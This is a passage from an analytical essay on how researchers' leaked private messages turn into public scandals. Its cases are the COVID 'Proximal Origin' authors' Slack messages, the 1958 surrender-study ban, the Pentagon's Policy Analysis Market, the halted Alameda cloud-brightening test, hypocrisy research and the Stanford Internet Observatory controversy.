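According to The Intercept's subheading, Andersen called a leak highly likely "after drafting a paper claiming the opposite". This overstates how firmly the early drafts rejected a leak. The Nation's *A House Subcommittee Releases Key Documents on the Pandemic Origin Paper* describes them as more neutral than the published version, and the draft Farrar circulated on 8 February still treated serial passage as a real possibility.

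Fouchier wanted to remove the discussion of a lab origin because he saw no evidence for one and thought that leaving it out would limit "new biosafety discussions" that might obstruct research. Holmes privately called his remarks "crap comments", and Andersen wrote that it would be "very foolhardy" to call a lab origin impossible when people in Wuhan were doing such work. Andersen also opposed publishing yet, because the evidence did not favour any of their three theories strongly enough and an open-ended article "could backfire".

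Four days later he offered the paper to *Nature*, and on 16 February the authors posted a version online. That day Andersen said of Tom Cotton, a Republican senator who had voiced suspicions about the Wuhan laboratory, that "the guy isn't totally wrong". On 20 February Rambaut wrote, "I literally swivel day by day thinking it is a lab escape or natural."

*Nature* rejected the paper. One reviewer had worried that even leaving the question of a laboratory origin open would feed conspiracy theories. Andersen replied to the editor on 20 February that the pangolin data did not help "refute a lab origin", which "must be considered as a serious scientific theory".

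Less than four weeks after that letter, the published version of "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" called every laboratory scenario implausible. The main new evidence since the letter was RmYN02. After seeing it, Holmes was "very strongly in favour of a natural origin". Andersen thought it supported an animal origin but wrote that "None of this disproves accidental lab infection". Garry said it did not rule laboratory passage in or out. On 25 February Rambaut noted that their analysis could not address whether a researcher had been infected by a natural virus, "so we shouldn't even mention it". Leaving that scenario out would have been sensible if the paper had rejected only the scenarios their analysis could address, but it rejected "any type" of laboratory scenario.

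The paper did caution that nobody could yet prove or disprove the other theories of the virus's origin, and that more data might change the balance of evidence. But when it appeared, Andersen told the press that "we can firmly determine that SARS-CoV-2 originated through natural processes", as quoted in Lab Manager's *COVID-19 Epidemic Has a Natural Origin, Scientists Say*. The headline of ABC's report, carried by Good Morning America, began "Sorry, conspiracy theorists."

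### Doubts after publication

On 3 April Andersen found older research in which coronaviruses grown in cells had amplified an insert similar to the furin site. He told the others that the finding did not contradict the paper but made "our 'definitely not passage' argument weaker".

Fauci cited the paper from the White House podium on 17 April. The same day, Andersen worried on Slack that "we can't fully disprove" that the virus had been grown in cell culture. "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" had argued that sugar molecules predicted to attach near the furin site suggested the virus had faced an immune system, which cell cultures lack. Andersen now thought the sugars might serve another purpose. The next day he said the paper's evidence against engineering was very strong but its evidence against culturing was not. Even so, he later said he was "going to die on this hill" and would talk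 to some reporters.

Andersen's sharpest doubts came on 11 June, after he realised that the furin site was exactly where earlier experimenters had inserted one into the original SARS virus. He wrote of "smoking(ish) guns" and said that the paper had been "pretty strong in saying 'there's no way'", but that he now had "less confidence in that statement". He also told his co-authors that the paper was wrong to say that laboratories across the world cultured bat viruses of this kind at a low level of biosafety. As far as he knew, only the Wuhan institute did.

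Holmes argued back for most of the afternoon. He said that furin sites were common in nature, and that the virus tended to lose its site when grown in culture, which was evidence against culture as the source. When Andersen offered to list what bothered him, Holmes asked him to include a column headed "possible natural explanation". After they moved to a video call, Andersen posted a bat emoji with the line "Eddie: 80/20 Kristian: 70/30", and Holmes changed his figure to 90/10.

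Paul's press release, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Slack Messages Reveal Proximal Origin Authors Privately Doubted the Science*, treats these figures as 20 and 30 per cent odds of a laboratory origin, which is surely right. It leaves out Andersen's remark in the same conversation that he did "still believe this is a natural virus", and his recollection that, on the data they had when writing the paper, he was "highly skewed towards 'natural'".

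The group returned to the question in September 2021, after someone leaked a rejected grant proposal called DEFUSE. EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, had submitted it in 2018 to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with the Wuhan institute and Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina. They had proposed putting furin sites into bat coronaviruses. Holmes found it "very striking" that a bat-derived virus with such a site then appeared in Wuhan, but added that there was still no evidence the laboratory had ever held SARS-CoV-2.

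Rambaut wrote, "We just need to re-convince ourselves it is coincidence." Roger Pielke Jr., an American science-policy scholar, took the title of his article *We Just Need to Re-Convince Ourselves It's Coincidence* from that message, and comments that it doesn't sound like a scientist following the evidence wherever it leads. He does not quote what Rambaut had written less than three minutes earlier: "If there is anything suspicious - better that we say it and then address it." The group then drew up a list of genomes to compare with the proposal and started work that morning.

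An hour later Rambaut told the others to "stay off email", or to "carefully curate some emails for the FOI records". He may have been half joking, but Andersen answered "Exactly" and suggested they investigate before starting an email chain. They were planning what a future records request would show, whatever they expected to find.

### The critics' case

Critics who say politics shaped the paper rely most on an exchange from 2 February 2020. Rambaut wrote of "the shit show that would happen if anyone serious accused the Chinese" of even an accidental release. He proposed saying they could not distinguish natural evolution from escape and were "content with ascribing it to natural processes". Andersen called this reasonable and said he hated it when politics "is injected into science". Collins, meanwhile, feared harm to "international harmony".

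Rambaut later told The New York Times that he had meant one shouldn't accuse people without evidence. That is a fair principle, but it would justify saying "we don't know" rather than calling a leak implausible.

The critics also have a stronger, scientific argument. Fouchier and Drosten's point about unknown viruses became one of the paper's main arguments, that an engineer would probably have used an existing genetic system for manipulating coronaviruses. Yet on 2 February Andersen had written that this argument was "not true", because researchers had built such a system for a bat virus "on a whim". Two analysts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency made a similar criticism in May 2020, without access to his messages. They objected that the paper relied on a guess about how an imaginary scientist would work and on the assumption that laboratories publish everything.

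In messages on 23 May 2020, Holmes discussed a project to find and sequence huge numbers of animal viruses. Working out which could infect people would take risky experiments on a vast scale, and he asked whether that was "surely" now an unacceptable risk, even if this virus was natural. Garry said the point needed to "see the light of day". Holmes did not know how to make it "without encouraging the lab escape crowd". Andersen replied, "Exactly - that's why I haven't said anything". Two experts held back a warning about future pandemics because it might help their opponents. The exchange deserves more attention than it has had, and neither Pielke's article nor the press release mentions it.

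The critics can make a serious charge that the authors thought the question was open for most of February, knew which of their arguments were weak, and published them with a confidence that officials then used to dismiss the whole idea of a leak. This charge doesn't require claiming that the authors secretly knew of a leak.

There is much less evidence for the charge that Fauci directed a cover-up. The House majority staff call it "a safe assumption" that Fauci, Collins or Farrar told the authors to lean further towards a natural origin, but cite no message in which any of the three did so. When Fauci saw a summary on 4 February, he asked about serial passage in laboratory mice, which does not look like an attempt to suppress the subject. The chairman, Brad Wenstrup, attributes the email about avoiding biosafety discussions to Fauci in the official transcript of the July 2023 hearing, *Investigating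 the Proximal Origin of a Cover Up* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, 2023), but his own staff's report correctly attributes it to Fouchier.

Andersen testified that Fauci had not influenced the work and that the only suggested edit came from Farrar, who wanted "unlikely" changed to "improbable". Gounder (2026), in *Fact-check*, concludes that the claim about Fauci's editing is overstated but that it is fair to criticize him for not disclosing his involvement. Gounder writes that Fauci received the paper only after the journal accepted it, but the emails show that he had been reading and questioning drafts since the first week of February, which he did not mention at the podium.

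### The authors' defence

Andersen said the 2023 releases showed "Scientists doing science and having private conversations", as quoted by Public, a newsletter hostile to him. Holmes had made a similar point in an email, saying his views had changed as data appeared and adding, "That's science". The Australian Academy of Science, in a statement supporting the authors, warned against attributing differences between early thoughts and later conclusions to pressure.

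This view has a good deal in its favor. Andersen took his suspicion straight to senior officials and to specialists who he knew might disagree. The pangolin virus and RmYN02 were real discoveries relevant to his concerns. In private, the authors kept testing one another's arguments, and they reopened the question twice when new information appeared. They also boasted and insulted people, but Goffman would expect that backstage, and it isn't evidence about a virus. Public's *Top Scientists Misled Congress About Covid Origins* counts nearly 60 private statements supporting a lab leak or engineering between 31 January and 28 February. Since Rambaut's view changed from day to day, a tally for February cannot show what he believed in mid-March.

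The messages of 11 June are the hardest to reconcile with the view that the paper was a lie. Andersen was criticising the paper to three colleagues he confided in, yet he still said that he had strongly favoured a natural origin when he wrote it. That fits his sworn testimony in 2023 that by publication he no longer found a culturing scenario plausible. His recollection three months later isn't proof of what he believed at the time, but he had little reason to pretend to these colleagues.

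Andersen's letter of 20 February to *Nature* is the most damaging document for the paper's defence. In it, he called a laboratory origin a serious theory. RmYN02 can explain why he became more confident over the next four weeks, but not why the paper called every form of that theory implausible, since he had said himself that the new virus did not disprove an accidental infection. Garry testified that the paper "specifically did not rule out a laboratory origin", but Andersen had privately summarised it as "there's no way".

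The authors published their move towards a natural origin within weeks, but their later doubts stayed on Slack until politicians obtained the messages. Scientists needn't announce every doubt, but Andersen was still explaining to policy-makers why the virus was natural, and by June he thought that one of the paper's factual claims was false and that two of its arguments had weakened. A short public correction would have closed most of the gap between the authors' public and private views.

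### Where the origin question stands

The messages don't settle where the virus came from. The authors were inferring its origin from genomes and published research, and none of them had inside knowledge of the Wuhan laboratory.

Much of the evidence for a natural origin comes from Wuhan's Huanan market, where traders sold live mammals. In *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2*, Pekar, Magee and colleagues (2022), including four of the *Nature Medicine* authors, argued that the virus jumped from animals to people more than once. Market swabs that tested positive for the virus also contained DNA from raccoon dogs and other susceptible animals, though U.S. Right to Know points to a later analysis that found no correlation between the virus and these animals' DNA. Gounder notes that the live mammals were gone before anyone sampled them, so nobody has found an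 infected one.

The evidence on the other side is the location of the outbreak, the DEFUSE proposal and the furin site itself. In 2023 several scientists told House investigators that they still knew of no other virus in the SARS group with such a site. Baric told Paul's staff in April 2026 that inserting the sites would have been his job, which suggests the plan was to do that step in North Carolina, not Wuhan.

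US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of the virus. In mid-2023 the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural transmission. The CIA was undecided then, but in January 2025 it favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group said the available evidence suggested an animal source, but that it could not exclude a laboratory accident because China had not provided the early genetic sequences and laboratory records it had requested.

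## What happened to analysts who were found studying shocking options?

Researchers can get into trouble for the subject they study even when they say the same things in private and in public. A government may want to know what could force it to surrender, or how likely a terrorist attack is, but a one-line description can make such research sound cowardly or callous. In 1958 the US Senate voted to ban federally funded studies of American surrender. In 2003 the Pentagon dropped a forecasting project a day after two senators attacked it. In 2024 a Californian city stopped a small test of cloud-making equipment, although the organisers' secrecy caused much of the anger.

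### The surrender study

Paul Kecskemeti worked in the social science division of RAND, a research organisation that served the US Air Force. His 1958 book, *Strategic Surrender*, asked how wars end. A review in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also titled *Strategic Surrender*, explained that fighting in twentieth-century wars might stop through a negotiated surrender, a revolution or a collapse into anarchy, but that soldiers somehow had to hand over to civilians. Most of the book was history, but according to American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004), a closing chapter argued that under some conditions the mere threat of a nuclear attack might make a country surrender. Kecskemeti also asked Americans to reconsider their dislike of compromise, but he did not propose a policy.

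In August 1958 Thomas Phillips, a retired brigadier general, wrote in the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* that three research agencies working for the Defense Department were studying whether the country could survive a nuclear attack and fight on, and that one of them was studying when surrender would be advisable. Phillips wanted to warn that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead militarily. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, put the article into the Congressional Record to make the same point.

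Many readers assumed that Phillips meant Kecskemeti's book, probably because of its title. He later explained in *More About Strategic Surrender* that he had meant work by a different agency, which he had not named. The Eisenhower administration gave conflicting accounts of that work. The president's press secretary said that nobody had spent public money on studying how or when the United States might surrender. But a Pentagon official had already told senators that part of a larger study of all-out war covered the conditions that might force either side to surrender. The magazine's editors, who had written that no such report existed, printed a correction. Phillips's story was therefore closer to the truth than the official denial, although studying what might force a country to surrender is very different from planning to surrender.

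Richard Russell, a Democratic senator from Georgia, responded with an amendment to a spending bill. When a colleague asked, he said he knew of no official prepared to surrender, but he wanted to assure Americans that their government would not consider surrender even as a theoretical exercise. One senator tried to bring the debate back to what the book contained. Another, Richard Neuberger, asked whether the Senate would also legislate, without a hearing, against a rumoured plan to paint the White House green. Several members saw that voting no would make them seem willing to surrender, while voting yes would imply that somebody had been planning it.

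The Senate passed the amendment by 88 votes to 2. Time called the affair "the year's silliest issue". According to the U.S. Code, the ban became law on 27 August, the same month Symington had raised the subject. It was still in the Code in October 2025, as the section *Study or plan of surrender; use of appropriations*. It bars the government from paying anyone to study "when and how or in what circumstances" it should surrender the country to a foreign power, and from paying the salary of an official who proposes or commissions such a study.

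It is hard to say what the country lost, because a study that nobody dares to propose leaves no record. American Diplomacy treats the law as having had no consequences, but the salary clause gave officials a personal reason to avoid the subject. Senator Styles Bridges wanted any government employee who had taken part in such work "promptly discharged". Another of the three agencies had estimated that a nuclear attack could kill between 15 million and 90 million Americans. Phillips argued that nobody could do such a study properly without considering whether to stop fighting while the losing side still had something to bargain with, a question the law discourages.

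### The Policy Analysis Market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract worth one dollar trades at 30 cents, the traders put the chance of the event at roughly 30 per cent. Anyone with evidence that the event is more likely than that can profit by buying, which pushes the price up. The price therefore reflects information from people who might never write a report or speak to one another.

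The Pentagon, through DARPA, funded the Policy Analysis Market to try this on eight Middle Eastern countries. Traders would have bet small sums on matters such as each country's economic growth, political stability and military activity. They could also have bet on combinations, such as whether unrest in one country would become more likely if American forces left another. Analysts could then have used the bets to see what traders expected a policy to do. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, helped design the market.

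The project's website also showed sample contracts on more lurid events, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. On 28 July 2003 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the market as government-sponsored betting on terrorism and assassination. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day. By 1 August the *Washington Post* was reporting that John Poindexter, the retired admiral whose office ran the project, would leave. Poindexter was already unpopular over a plan to search Americans' personal data for signs of terrorism, so he was poorly placed to defend the market.

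The senators had reasons to object to the market. Someone planning an attack could bet on it, and many people find it repellent for a government to reward a correct guess about a killing. The low stakes made the market a poor way to finance terrorism, but the moral objection applies to bets of any size.

The Pentagon had not hidden the project. A list on Hanson's university website, *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market*, includes a television interview called "Trading war futures" from 14 March 2003 and a front-page *Chicago Tribune* article from three days later. Neither caused a controversy. The same facts became a scandal in July, when two senators chose the most shocking examples and described them to an audience that had never heard of the project.

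Hanson later tried to measure whether journalists who knew more about the market liked it better. In *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, he analysed 396 media articles. Independent raters scored the impression each article gave on a seven-point scale from least to most favourable, as Econlib's *Terrorism Betting Markets* explains. Hanson then compared the scores with six signs that an article was likely to be well informed:

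- It mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge of the project.
- It appeared longer after the July storm.
- It was longer.
- It was news rather than opinion.
- It appeared in a more prestigious publication.
- It appeared in a publication that came out less often, such as a monthly rather than a daily.

All six features were associated with more favourable coverage. Hanson also ran a multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. It predicted that a 2,000-word news article in a prestigious monthly would give a solidly favourable impression if it mentioned an insider and was published a hundred days after the controversy.

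Econlib suggests that journalists became more favourable as they learned more. That may be right, but Hanson was defending his own project, and none of his six signs measures knowledge directly. The people with first-hand knowledge were largely those who had built the market, so a reporter who rang one of them was likely to hear the case for it. Later coverage may also have been more favourable because the Pentagon had already cancelled the project. Its opponents then had little reason to keep attacking it, and the idea that it might have worked gave magazines a fresh angle. The study is good evidence that later and longer coverage was more favourable, but weaker evidence that knowledge was the reason.

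Nobody found out whether the market would have forecast anything well, which is presumably why Hanson (2007), in *The Policy Analysis Market*, called it a "thwarted experiment". US intelligence agencies later ran their own prediction market, and its forecasts were often more accurate than conventional analysis. But analysts hardly used it, citing it and a related forecasting programme in about two finished reports a year, and the market has since closed. Political controversy was evidently not the only obstacle to using such markets. Commercial markets have done much better. In the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, the host notes that platforms such as Kalshi and Polymarket have taken off, and gives the start of a war as an example of something people might want to forecast.

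### The cloud test in Alameda

Marine cloud brightening is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying fine particles of sea salt into low clouds over the ocean. Water vapour condenses on the particles, so the cloud forms more and smaller droplets and reflects more sunlight. It is a form of solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight to counter global warming. Critics fear that such methods could disrupt the weather, or that temperatures would jump if somebody started using them and then stopped.

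On 2 April 2024 researchers from the University of Washington began testing a sprayer on the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier and museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. They wanted to measure the particles it produced in outdoor air. Their partners were the nonprofit SRI International and SilverLining, a group that promotes research on solar geoengineering. The work was meant to last for months, but the sprayer ran for only about 20 minutes.

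The organisers told few people about the test because they feared critics would try to stop it, according to *The New York Times*, as quoted in Scientific American. The *Times* and a local paper had exclusive access, and Alameda's mayor, Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft, learned of the test from the *Times*. Hostile coverage came quickly. Blaze Media's *Scientists just test-fired a cloud device over American soil* described the ship as the launch site for "a controversial new war in the skies". By 4 May the city had told the researchers to stop, citing possible health concerns, according to the University of Washington's *Cloud brightening study in California is halted by local officials*. City officials also said that the museum's lease did not allow the experiment. In June the council voted unanimously against letting it resume.

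A year later a freedom-of-information request exposed the planning. Hiar (2025), in *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show*, reported for Politico's E&E News on more than 400 documents the university had released. In August 2023, before a meeting with museum officials, a team member texted that they should get help with an air-quality review but added, "I'd avoid scaring them overly". The team member wanted the museum to assume "that things are a go". That November a publicist for SilverLining told the team, in bold, underlined text, not to mention the Alameda study to a visiting National Public Radio reporter.

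These messages show a team managing what outsiders heard, but the context makes them less damning. The text was about museum staff, who knew something was planned, and its author was arranging a safety review. NPR told Hiar that the researchers did discuss Alameda with the reporter, who covered the experiment five months later. When one team member suggested paying the museum to stay closed during the tests, another objected that residents might find this even more troubling.

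The documents about a possible follow-up test did more damage. In a 2023 research plan, part of a funding request to a charity, the researchers described a later test over 3,900 square miles of ocean. They wrote that its effect on clouds could be "readily detectable from space". It would go ahead only if the Alameda test succeeded, and they estimated that the two tests would cost $10 million to $20 million in total.

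Sarah Doherty, the programme's director, admitted in SRM360's *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda* (2025) that her team "waited too long to share information", but categorically denied that it was working towards the ocean experiment. She said Hiar had combined theoretical descriptions, based on published papers, with meetings about something else. Scientists had described such tests in print for years, but a description sent to a possible funder, with a budget and a condition for going ahead, looks more like an ambition than a thought experiment. Residents could hardly have connected a museum exhibit with a technical paper about the open ocean.

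The team had hoped to use government ships and aircraft. On 14 June 2024, after the council's vote, Doherty told colleagues that federal aircraft were not "going to happen any time soon". In August 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency added that year's revelations to its *Frequent Questions* page on geoengineering and said the cancelled test might have been the precursor to a larger, undisclosed one.

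### Would more openness have helped?

Early publication did not protect the surrender study or the prediction market from political attack. Senators could have read Kecskemeti's book in 1958, and newspapers had described the market months before the controversy. In both cases politicians reacted to a short description, and anyone who defended the details risked appearing soft on surrender or terrorism. Publication did let later reviewers check and explain what Kecskemeti had written, and it meant nobody could fairly accuse the market's designers of hiding it. People who discuss pivotal acts on open AI safety forums have the same limited protection.

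Better-informed coverage mostly came too late. Phillips's correction appeared after the surrender ban had become law, and Hanson's ideal article would have come out ninety-nine days after the Pentagon cancelled the market. But quick decisions don't explain every case. Alameda took two months to decide, and its council heard from both supporters and opponents before all five members voted no.

In Alameda, secrecy probably did more immediate harm than the idea itself. The test was small, and Daniele Visioni, an atmospheric scientist at Cornell University, told Hiar that even the proposed ocean experiment would be unlikely to alter the weather. The mayor's first complaint was that nobody had told her. Michael Brune, a former head of the Sierra Club who lives in Alameda and advised one of the programme's donors, called the controversy "pretty predictable".

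The organisers may still have been right that critics would try to stop them. An early briefing might not have settled Ashcraft's other question, which was where the technology was "leading to". Tennessee passed a ban in 2024 on deliberately modifying sunlight or weather, and Florida followed in June 2025, before Hiar published the documents. David Keith, who helped lead a Harvard geoengineering experiment that was cancelled after objections in Sweden, argues that scientists will not do controversial research at all if it must wait for large-scale consensus.

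Shaun Fitzgerald, who directs a climate-repair centre at the University of Cambridge, gave SRM360 the counterexample of cloud-brightening tests over the Great Barrier Reef, where local and Indigenous people take an active part. The comparison suggests that consultation helps, but Australians near the reef also stand to gain from cooler water, whereas Alameda was asked to host a test with no particular local benefit.

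Geoengineering researchers still hold some discussions in private. In November 2026, Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* reported on a gathering of researchers, advocates and funders. A closed meeting is easier to defend than an unannounced outdoor test, because residents have a much stronger claim to know what somebody is spraying in their town than what scientists say to each other at a conference.

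## How do opponents turn messages into a scandal, and when are they right?

An embarrassing message does little harm until someone obtains it, finds the damaging lines and persuades a large audience to care. The cases so far went through these stages in roughly the same order, although the people involved, who might include a hacker, a blogger and a senator, seldom had a common plan.

### From the archive to the front page

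Opponents first obtain the messages, then select from them. Somebody broke into a server at East Anglia, and a congressional subcommittee collected the COVID authors' Slack messages. Whoever released the climate emails put out only a small part of what was on the server, and most of the public heard only a few phrases, such as "hide the decline". A phrase works best if it sounds incriminating to someone who doesn't know the background. Selection isn't dishonest in itself, since few people will read a thousand emails and a fair reporter has to choose too. It becomes quote mining when the selected phrase is misleading out of context.

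Opponents also give the affair a name that implies wrongdoing. They called the climate emails "Climategate," after Watergate, and the House staff put "cover-up" in the title of their report on the COVID paper. People can then repeat the accusation without reading the messages. Timing matters too. The House staff published their report on the day two of the paper's authors testified. The climate emails appeared shortly before the Copenhagen negotiations, which looks deliberate, though we can only guess at the hacker's motive.

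A small outlet can start a scandal, but it usually takes a larger outlet or a politician to make it national news, as Senator Symington did with the story about surrender studies. Some politicians can also compel people to hand over more documents, which makes later releases easier. More climate emails and COVID messages came out years after the first ones. Late releases revive a story, but they can also help the accused if they show replies as well as accusations, as Senator Paul's extracts did.

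### Why a private-public gap persuades

People seem to resent being misled more when the person who misled them also claimed the moral high ground. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) tested this in five online studies. They theorise that condemning bad behaviour signals that you behave well yourself. If a colleague says that cheating is wrong, we assume she doesn't cheat. A hypocrite gets credit for virtue she doesn't have, and people dislike her for the false signal, not just for the inconsistency.

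*We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which 619 participants read four stories about possible wrongdoing, including an athlete taking banned drugs and a student cheating on a take-home chemistry exam. The researchers varied who condemned the behaviour and whether participants learned how the character they were judging had behaved. Participants rated that character more favourably for condemning the behaviour, but only when they had no information about the character's own conduct. In the second study, condemning a behaviour improved a person's reputation more than simply saying that she didn't do such things.

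The third study compared hypocrites with liars. Its 451 participants read about people who, for example, downloaded music illegally after condemning it, after denying that they did it, or after saying nothing. On a scale where higher was better, hypocrites averaged 32, liars 36 and people who had said nothing 45. The difference between hypocrites and liars was small. A later replication with 338 participants again found that liars scored lower than people who had said nothing, but it was too small to settle whether hypocrites scored lower than liars.

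In the fourth study, which matters most for researchers, "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it, fared no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the fifth, confessing to an unrelated but equally serious offence did not help. This suggests that researchers who publicly admit a particular doubt have much less to fear if a private message about it gets out. A general statement that "science is uncertain" may not protect them.

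That is an extrapolation, because the participants were judging misconduct by invented individuals, not overconfidence by research groups. A scientist who privately thinks a laboratory leak is likely but publicly calls it implausible has not condemned anything. *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?*, from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, offers closer evidence. It reports that people who went against a belief seemed more hypocritical if they had stated it confidently than if they had stated it with doubt. *Intergenerational Hypocrisy* (2026) found that people see an organisation as hypocritical when one generation of members preaches something that another did not practise. A young organisation would be less exposed to this charge, but critics could use old forum posts against a community in a similar way.

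The penalty also depends on who is judging. Jordan and Sommers (2022), in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, concluded that hypocrites sometimes escape it. *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* reports two studies with 962 participants. Participants blamed a person more for the same environmental damage if that person had spoken up for the climate. The effect was weaker among strong supporters of climate policy, and when the hypocrite was on the participant's own political side. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people mostly point out inconsistency when they want to dismiss a message that threatens them. That may well be true of many critics of climate science, but the inconsistency they point out can be real even if their motive is poor.

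### How alarm spreads

The social amplification of risk framework, which risk researchers have used since 1988, can help explain how an email reaches millions of people. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes how news of a hazard passes through "amplification stations", such as scientists, journalists, campaign groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Each one selects part of the message, rewords it, adds a judgement and passes it on, so alarm can grow or fade at every step. The reaction then has further effects, known as ripples, including lost sales, new rules and distrust of the institutions in charge. The framework's designers wanted to explain why people sometimes worry a great deal about risks that experts rate as low, and hardly at all about others, such as natural radon gas.

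*Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes how worrying but unpublished research findings set off heavy media coverage of genetically modified food, and people came to see more risk in it and less benefit. The fear seemed to subside along with the coverage, but people still saw less benefit at least a year later.

Exposed messages plausibly spread in the same way. Kasperson and colleagues cite an experiment in which messages about a risk became shorter and less accurate as people passed them along a chain of ten, and an email thread contains a lot of context that could be lost. The surrender controversy also led to a law that is still in force.

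Critics object that nobody can test the framework, and its defenders answer that it is useful for organising evidence even if it predicts nothing. Another weakness is that the word "amplification" suggests that the experts judged the matter correctly and everyone else distorted it, which is the point in dispute when the scandal is about the experts' own honesty.

### The Stanford Internet Observatory

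Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, founded the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2019 to study the abuse of social media. Before the 2020 US election, the Observatory formed the Election Integrity Partnership with the University of Washington, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and Graphika, an analysis firm. The analysts, mostly undergraduates, tracked viral rumours about voting, such as claims of ballots in dumpsters and votes from dead people. They logged each rumour as a "ticket" in Jira, a project-management program. Election officials and others could send in tips. When a post seemed to break a platform's rules, the analysts sometimes passed the ticket to the platform.

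Stanford University's *Stanford files amicus brief in Murthy v. Missouri* states that the partnership reported 4,784 web addresses. The platforms acted on 35 per cent of them, usually by adding a label with a link to reliable election information.

In 2021 the four groups and several others ran the Virality Project, which followed rumours about COVID-19 vaccines. It published weekly briefings to help health officials and doctors answer the rumours. Renée DiResta, who helped lead both projects, says in *Virality Project* (2026) that the researchers contacted platforms in about 19 per cent of cases.

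DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, recounts that the accusations began with a blog, when Mike Benz, a former Trump administration official, started claiming in late 2022 that the partnership had got 22 million tweets censored. The researchers had produced that figure themselves, but it was a count, made after the election, of all tweets that mentioned one of the ten most viral rumours. By then Elon Musk had bought Twitter and was letting selected journalists see its internal records, and they published their findings as the "Twitter Files". One of them, Matt Taibbi, took up Benz's theory, and Musk spread it to millions of people. The Washington Times (2023) reported that on 17 March 2023 Taibbi called the Virality Project an "Orwellian proof-of-concept" for a kind of censorship that prioritised political narrative over fact. Critics called the supposed wider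 system the "Censorship Industrial Complex".

Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, used the accusations to justify subpoenas. In May 2023 America First Legal, a group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued the researchers and their institutions on behalf of Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist, and Jim Hoft, who runs the right-wing website The Gateway Pundit. Both said the projects had censored them. That November the House Judiciary Committee published a report with "Pseudo-experts" in its title and released data from the tickets. A year later, one of its subcommittees published a 17,019-page report, according to Fox News' *House Weaponization panel releases 17,000-page report exposing 'two-tiered system of government'* (2024).

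The observatory closed. Stamos, who was also its main fundraiser, left in November 2023 and cited the toll of political pressure. In June 2024 Stanford cut several jobs and did not renew DiResta's contract, according to MDWiki's *Stanford Internet Observatory*. Republican lawmakers had threatened to cut federal funding to universities that study propaganda. Stanford denied at the time that it was dismantling the programme. DiResta says that the university spent millions defending the researchers in court but closed the observatory because of lawsuits, subpoenas and politics.

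The courts moved more slowly. In a separate case brought by Missouri and Louisiana, Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, restricted contact between much of the government and the platforms on 4 July 2023. His order also covered the government's work with Stanford, but an appeals court reversed that part in September. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue because they could not trace a harm to the officials they blamed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett called some of the lower courts' findings "clearly erroneous" (Michigan Public, 2024). Doughty dismissed the suit against the researchers on 1 July 2026, after three years. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* adds that he soon changed the order so that the plaintiffs may sue again.

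The states did win a settlement from the Justice Department in March 2026. The decree stops three health and security agencies from coercing social media companies to remove content, according to MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms* describes it as a narrow ten-year order, without admission of wrongdoing, that still allows ordinary contact.

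### Did the researchers help to censor lawful speech?

Shellenberger (2023), another of the Twitter Files journalists, told Congress that a federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had created the Election Integrity Partnership, and that both projects urged platforms to censor ordinary citizens and elected officials. Stanford denies that CISA had any part in creating it. The critics have a better argument that doesn't depend on a government plot. Election officials sent tips about what citizens were saying, a university team turned some of them into reports, and private companies could then remove posts that the government had no power to ban. Even if each step was lawful, someone whose post was removed has reason to object to the whole arrangement.

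Stanford replied that the platforms made every decision and most often did nothing. It compared a report from the researchers to a letter asking a newspaper editor for a correction, which the writer has a constitutional right to send and the editor may ignore. That is a good legal argument, but the researchers shared a ticketing system with the platforms, so they had a closer working relationship than the comparison suggests.

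The university's denials went too far. On the day of Taibbi's thread, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Background on the SIO's Projects on Social Media* said that the partnership "did not make recommendations to the platforms about what actions they should take". Doughty's 2026 ruling, which Techdirt quotes at length, contradicts this. Nineteen tickets from the two projects involved Hoft or his website, and on some of them the researchers recommended that platforms remove his posts. Techdirt is firmly on the researchers' side, so it had no reason to exaggerate this.

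Almost all of the same ruling's other findings go against the plaintiffs. The platforms' answers to the nineteen tickets varied, and some said that the post broke no rule. Hines's content appeared in only one ticket, which an analyst had marked as out of scope. Doughty agreed that the evidence gave no factual basis for saying the researchers had coerced any platform into censoring the two plaintiffs. Rulings on standing don't decide whether officials put improper pressure on platforms in other cases. The Louisiana Attorney General still quotes three dissenting Supreme Court justices, who called the conduct of high-ranking officials "blatantly unconstitutional".

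### Telling disclosure from distortion

Three questions help to separate a scandal that tells the public something it needed to know from one that depends on a misleading extract:

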